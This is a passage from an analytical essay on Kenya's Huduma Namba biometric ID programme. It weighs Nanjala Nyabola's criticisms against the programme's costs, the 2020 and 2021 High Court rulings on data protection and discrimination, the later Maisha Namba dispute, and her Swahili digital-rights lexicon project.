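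The design of Huduma Namba gives Nyabola's expectation some support. Many people's new number was just their old identity card number with "10" in front. In late 2020 a minister announced that the new card would replace the identity card from December 2021, although most adults needed an identity card to get the new one.

Still, Nyabola acknowledged that Huduma Namba might be a break with the past and include marginalised groups better, noting that it covered women and children. Women had been eligible for identity cards since 1978, so the inclusion of children was the more important change. A Nubian child who enrolled at six would already have an official number at 18, which might have made vetting harder to justify, but the child would still have needed a birth certificate.

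Nubian leaders had hopes for the programme. Shafi Ali, chairman of the Nubian Rights Forum, said Matiang'i had personally promised him that it would help undocumented Nubians gain recognition. The UN refugee agency also supported the programme at first, hoping it would help refugees integrate.

A design more like India's Aadhaar might have helped more. Anyone who lives in India can enrol in Aadhaar, so officials do not have to decide who is a citizen. People without documents can enrol through an "introducer", someone with papers who vouches for them, an option Huduma Namba lacked. But an introducer rule does not guarantee inclusion. By 2015, only 0.03 per cent of people with an Aadhaar number had enrolled that way, which may mean that few Indians needed an introducer or that few could find one.

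Nyabola's claim is too strong if it means that technical design makes no difference. A register that accepted every resident could have let people avoid vetting, at least for services that don't depend on citizenship. But choosing that design and telling chiefs to follow it would have been political decisions for the government.

### Efficiency and its price

Nyabola distrusted the argument that better data would make government more efficient. She called this way of thinking the "McKinseyfication" of government, after the management consultancy. She pointed to Kenya's Integrated Financial Management Information System, introduced in 2013, as evidence that such systems often don't produce the promised benefits.

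One disappointing identity system doesn't show that all of them fail. *A Single Source of Truth* describes the older Integrated Population Registration System as a comparative success because it let companies check customers' identities for a small fee. This makes checks more efficient, but it mostly helps people who already have identity papers.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Nyabola argued that registration was taking the place of harder work. She compared the more than 6 million US dollars she said the government had spent on Huduma Namba with Kenya's total of only 518 intensive-care beds. Her cost figure was much too low. Before the main drive, Kibicho expected it to cost 5 to 6 billion shillings, or about 50 to 60 million dollars at roughly 100 shillings to the dollar. Weitzberg (2019), in *Kenya's Controversial Biometric Project Is Shrouded in Secrecy*, also gives 60 million dollars.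 Nyabola probably dropped a zero when converting the currency. The Star's earlier figure of 6 million shillings was almost certainly a mistake for 6 billion.

The final bill was higher still. Business Daily's *Low budget signals Huduma cards scaledown* put the cost of the 2019 registration at 9.6 billion shillings, about 96 million dollars. According to The Standard's *MPs call for special audit on Huduma Namba deal*, up to 10 billion had been spent by December 2022. President William Ruto later put the cost at almost 15 billion and called the programme "a complete fraud". His figure should be treated with some caution, because he had been deputy president when the programme began and was about to launch a replacement.

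The correction makes Nyabola's comparison more striking, but it still does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to hospitals. The 9.6 billion shillings comes to about 255 shillings, or 2.50 dollars, for each of the 37.7 million people registered, which would have been cheap for a system that worked.

Nyabola's complaint that the government had offered no clear cost-benefit analysis was harder to answer. In 2023 a parliamentary committee asked Raymond Omollo, then the senior civil servant at the interior ministry, whether taxpayers had got value for money. He said he was "unable to competently answer" and suggested a special audit.

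## What did the courts decide, and what happened afterwards?

On 30 January 2020 three judges of the High Court of Kenya allowed the government to go ahead with Huduma Namba, on condition that it first enacted "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework". They struck down the powers to collect DNA and GPS coordinates but left the rest of the law in place. The petitioners won most of their argument about data protection and lost on public consultation and discrimination.

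The Nubian Rights Forum brought the case with the Kenya Human Rights Commission (a campaign group) and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights (a state body). According to the timeline in *HUDUMA NAMBA JUDGEMENT SUMMARY* (Mutung'u and Satar, 2020), the court issued interim orders in April 2019 that partly allowed the project, and heard the petitions that September. Mass registration had ended by then.

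People described the outcome in opposite ways. The Standard's *Huduma Namba rollout gets High Court backing* said the court had conditionally cleared the project, while Namati titled its press release "Huduma Namba Stopped!" The newspaper's account was closer to the wording of the order, but in practice the government could not use the system until it had met the condition.

### Had Parliament consulted the public?

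The petitioners argued that Parliament had given people too little time to comment on the bill, which amended 68 Acts. The National Assembly advertised it in two newspapers on 7 May 2018 and asked for comments by 14 May.

The judges replied that the bill had been public since 10 April and that the relevant committee did not discuss it until mid-June. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights had sent its own memorandum on 25 May, after the deadline. The judges took this as evidence that people could still take part, and concluded that the consultation was sufficient.

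The use of an omnibus law was a harder question, because a 2016 High Court ruling had said that such laws "ought to be confined" to minor, uncontroversial changes. Two of the three judges had sat on that case. They now stressed the word "ought" and found that the omnibus procedure had not limited participation in this instance, although they accepted that omnibus bills generally make it harder for the public to examine what Parliament is doing.

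This seems generous to Parliament. A human rights commission with lawyers on its staff can find one clause in a bill that amends 68 Acts, but that is weak evidence that other people could find it. The judges themselves quoted an earlier ruling that a legislature should not leave citizens to "scavenge" for news of a bill, and should reach them through churches, mosques and vernacular radio.

The ruling addresses only part of Nyabola's critique. She used the phrase "roadside declaration" to describe the ministry's announcement in February 2019, whereas the judges considered how Parliament had passed the amendment in 2018. They showed there had been more consultation than her article suggested. But the amendment's validity did not settle whether officials could then threaten people with the loss of services.

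### DNA, GPS and fingerprints

The judges struck down the government's powers to collect DNA and GPS coordinates. The government had promised not to use these powers, but officials could abuse them for as long as they remained in the law. DNA can reveal a person's parentage and likely diseases, so it also exposes relatives who never registered. GPS coordinates could help officials track people or put them on watchlists.

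The order declares the collection unconstitutional "to the extent that it is not authorised and specifically anchored in empowering legislation", so Parliament could try again by passing a detailed law.

The judges held, however, that the other biometric data was necessary for identifying people and that collecting it did not in itself violate the right to privacy. They also accepted that the benefits the government claimed for the system were in the public interest. These findings went against Nyabola's most radical objection, which was to the state making people hand over data about their own bodies. The judges were much more receptive to her narrower objection that the state was doing so without adequate legal limits.

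### A data protection law that was not yet working

Parliament passed the Data Protection Act in November 2019, after the hearing, while the judges were preparing their decision. The Speaker of the National Assembly asked the court how to proceed, and the judges invited everyone to comment on the new Act.

The Act removed the petitioners' simplest argument, that no such law existed. But the judges found that the government had not yet put the Act into practice. It had not appointed a Data Commissioner to enforce it or registered the organisations that handled personal data. It still had to write regulations on several important matters, including when the commissioner could exempt someone from the Act and how government departments could share data. The Act also did not define a child, although NIIMS registered children.

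NIIMS also had no specific rules on its own operation and security. The government instead described technical protections, saying that registration kits encrypted the data as they collected it and that the central database held only encrypted templates. Other agencies' databases could query NIIMS to confirm someone's identity, but NIIMS could not access those databases.

If that description was accurate, the central register would not have contained anyone's hospital or tax file, which addresses part of the worry about linking records. Other agencies could still have used Huduma Namba to match their files with each other's. The petitioners also complained that nobody outside government could check these claims. They lost on that point because they had never formally requested the information.

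The judges accepted much of the evidence from Tom Fisher, a researcher at Privacy International. He warned of "function creep", in which officials find new uses for a database because the data is already there. The judges added that misuse of biometric data is irreversible, since people cannot change their fingerprints as they would a password. They named surveillance, profiling, discrimination and identity theft as possible results, and thought decentralised systems carried these risks too.

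Two groups on the government's side replied that millions of Kenyans already trust Facebook and Tinder with their most private data. The comparison is weak because people can refuse to join those services without losing access to hospitals.

Kenya's constitution lets the state limit the right to privacy if the limit is reasonable and justifiable. The judges drew on a test that Canadian and Jamaican courts had used:

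- The law must have a proper purpose.
- The measure must be carefully designed to achieve that purpose.
- It must restrict the right as little as possible.
- The benefit must be greater than the harm.

The judges accepted that identifying people was a proper purpose, but they found no justification for collecting the data without a comprehensive legal framework. The government had offered no reason for the lack of one, and the judges thought it had rushed the process.

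This part of the judgment supports Nyabola most strongly. She had objected to the missing law, and the judges went further by holding that passing one was not enough. They confirmed a risk of surveillance but did not find that anyone had already misused the data.

### Why the discrimination claim failed

The Nubian Rights Forum argued, much as Nyabola did, that a register based on existing identity papers would carry over the discrimination in how people got those papers. It also warned that officials, who recorded each person as a citizen or a foreigner at enrolment, might enrol a Nubian citizen as a foreigner. Nyabola's main texts don't mention this danger.

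The judges rejected the claim for two reasons, the first of which was legal. The amendment applied to everyone in Kenya and did not mention vetting. The legal basis for vetting was section 8(1A) of the Registration of Persons Act, which Parliament had added through a security law in 2014. The petitioners had not challenged that section, so the judges said they could not rule on it in this case.

Their other reason was a lack of evidence. Ahmed Khalil Kafe, a Nubian and former police officer born in 1946, testified that officials had sent him away when he tried to get a Huduma Namba in April 2019. He had lost his identity card in 1972 and applied for a replacement only in November 2018. The judges found his account inconsistent and not very reliable.

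Another witness, Fatuma Abdirahman, said that Nubians in the Kibra area of Nairobi could apply for identity cards only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, when the vetting committees sat. She also said that the Nubian Rights Forum had helped more than 3,200 people apply for documents. The judges counted this kind of cooperation with officials against the claim. They also cited a letter of thanks the Forum had sent to the registration bureau in 2017, which they thought suggested "a community that is happy" with its progress.

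The point about Kafe is fair, but the rest of this reasoning is less convincing. If 3,200 people needed an organisation's help to get ordinary papers, the papers may have been hard to get. A polite letter to an office whose cooperation the Forum needed is also poor evidence that its members were content.

The legal reasoning is open to criticism too. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that a law can discriminate unfairly if it "perpetuates or does nothing to remedy existing disadvantages". The document requirement might well fail that test, but the judges did not pursue this. They relied mainly on the fact that the amendment did not distinguish between Nubians and other Kenyans.

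The judges were more sympathetic to concerns about exclusion in general. They accepted that some people might be left out because they lacked papers or had poor fingerprints, and said that the new regulations must provide a way to enrol them. But they did not think this risk made the system unconstitutional. They also considered whether Huduma Namba was compulsory and a condition for getting services, but their summary of findings gives no clear answer, which left Nyabola's objection to coercion largely unresolved.

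Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* divided the judgment into clear wins, small steps forward and disappointing losses, and listed discrimination among the losses. This assessment seems about right, though the organisation was not neutral, since Fisher was its researcher.

### Nyabola's accounts of the ruling

According to CHRGJ, Nyabola said in October 2020 that the court had held that the scheme could not proceed without appropriate data protection and privacy safeguards. She called the case an inspiring example of grassroots activism and litigation. She also credited Indian activists and lawyers, whose experience with Aadhaar had helped Kenyan organisations prepare their arguments.

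This accurately summarises the main order, but the write-up does not mention that the discrimination claim failed. The omission is significant because the talk was about exclusion. Nyabola may have discussed the failed claim and the student who wrote the account left it out.

Her 2024 article, *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, is less accurate. She wrote that registration could not continue until certain issues had been addressed, "including the passing of a data protection act" and the creation of a data protection commissioner. Parliament had already passed the Act by the time of the judgment, and the judges required a working commissioner and detailed regulations. Her source for this passage was Namati's "Stopped!" press release rather than the judgment, which may explain the mistake.

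She also wrote in the article that the legal challenge "escalated the implementation" of the data protection law. This claim is more plausible, since Parliament passed the Act within about two months of the hearing, although a bill had been under discussion since 2018 and other pressures may also have contributed.

### The 2021 ruling on the cards

The government published two sets of regulations in October 2020, and the first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office that November. These steps formally met much of the court's condition, but they did less for people without documents, because the new rules still required them.

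On 18 November 2020 the government decided to roll out the physical Huduma cards. Within a week the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that works on constitutional law, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai had gone to court. They relied on section 31 of the Data Protection Act, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID*. The section requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment "prior to the processing" if its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and the government had not done one.

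On 14 October 2021, Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya quashed the government's decision to roll out Huduma cards and ordered it to carry out a data protection impact assessment. The case was *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021).

Most of the data was collected before the Act was passed. Ngaah held that the Act applied retrospectively to that data, according to ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation. Without this ruling, the Act might not have covered one of the largest collections of personal data in Kenya's history, even though Parliament passed it partly in response to that collection.

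The ruling comes close to Nyabola's complaint that the state had started registering people before it had rules to protect them. But it came after people had registered, and an earlier assessment could have led officials to collect less data or store it differently. By September 2021, officials said they had issued more than 10 million cards, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*. Some of these may have been printed but never collected, given how few people had responded to the first batches. An assessment is also only a procedure, so a government can write a poor one and continue with the programme.

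The government appealed and asked the Court of Appeal to suspend Ngaah's orders in the meantime, but three judges refused in early 2022. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reports that they refused because the government was already complying with the orders, which left nothing to suspend, and because it had come to court too late. The judges decided only whether to suspend the orders, so they did not endorse Ngaah's reading of the Act.

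### The same mistake with Maisha Namba

The next government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, which has four parts: a personal number, an identity card with a chip, a digital identity and a National Master Population Register. In December 2023 the High Court ordered the government to pause all four until they complied with the Data Protection Act. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the problem was again a missing data protection impact assessment.

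The government had less excuse this time, because Ngaah had explained the requirement two years earlier. The episode gives some support to Nyabola's view that a new system does not by itself change how a government behaves. But it also shows that the law had improved, because in 2023 critics could use a data protection law to stop a national programme, at least temporarily.

One of Nyabola's objections, the missing law, had therefore been answered by the time Maisha Namba started, though the government still had to obey that law. Replacing one number with another would not end exclusion through vetting, because vetting rested on the 2014 provision and the habits of local officials. The 2020 judgment shows more clearly than Nyabola did that anyone who wants the courts to end vetting has to challenge section 8(1A) or the way officials apply it.

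### Finding words for privacy

Nyabola responded by working on language. She told Quartz that during the Huduma Namba campaign "we didn't really have the language and the tools" to explain the programme to people who were not specialists or did not speak English.

The government published the bill for the 2018 amendment in the Kenya Gazette, which Nyabola says has no Swahili translation, and the National Assembly advertised it in two English-language newspapers. The judges counted both as notice to the public, though neither did much to inform people who read mainly Swahili.

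In her 2024 article, Nyabola also gives the example of the Security Laws (Amendment) Act of 2014, which she says extended state surveillance in ways that much of the country could not follow. The same law added vetting committees to the Registration of Persons Act. She also cites a 2018 study of telemedicine in which Kenyan patients could not give informed consent because key terms had no adequate Swahili translation. Although it concerns healthcare, the study is probably her best evidence that missing vocabulary can affect whether people understand what they are agreeing to.

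Nyabola's Kiswahili Digital Rights Project (Kiswahili is the Swahili word for the language) produced the 52 translations. They appear in *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali* (Chimerah, Juma and colleagues, 2023), a lexicon by ten contributors that Nyabola coordinated. Kedolwa Waziri, who wrote about her own vetting, designed the lexicon. Its first entry is *alogaridhimu* ("algorithm"), defined as a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. The project also included speakers of Sheng, the Swahili-based urban slang that many young Kenyans use, and tried to choose words that people would actually say.

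The project turned the terms into playing cards and produced a teaching manual in English and Swahili. It held three half-day workshops with Amnesty Kenya, for a total of 54 teachers. Nyabola also founded a Swahili prize for science fiction and wrote about data rights for Taifa Leo, Kenya's main Swahili newspaper. She says that the paper stopped replying to her after publishing her article and that she never learned why.

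*Digital Rights Projects*, on the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project's website, claims that until recently Swahili had no words for "surveillance" or "data privacy". This is probably an overstatement in the case of privacy, since the headline of Nyabola's Taifa Leo article uses *faragha*, an established Swahili word for privacy or seclusion. Campaigners may instead have lacked an agreed way to apply such words to databases.

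The evidence that the project worked is thin. Nyabola reports that the teachers found the workshops engaging and that many invited the project to their schools. This shows interest, but nobody tested what the teachers or their pupils had learned, or checked whether anyone later commented on a bill or challenged an official. Fifty-four teachers is also a very small number for a whole country.

Nyabola cites mobile money as a sign of what translation can do, because Kenyan phone companies let customers use it in English or Swahili. But people had other reasons to adopt mobile money, such as sending cash to relatives, so its success is weak evidence that offering both languages made a difference.

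Swahili is also a limited remedy because many of the Somali Kenyans who face vetting speak Somali at home. By December 2022, others had begun work on a Somali version of the project. Lack of money had prevented any workshops in Tanzania, and Nyabola was still planning follow-up sessions to examine whether the method worked.
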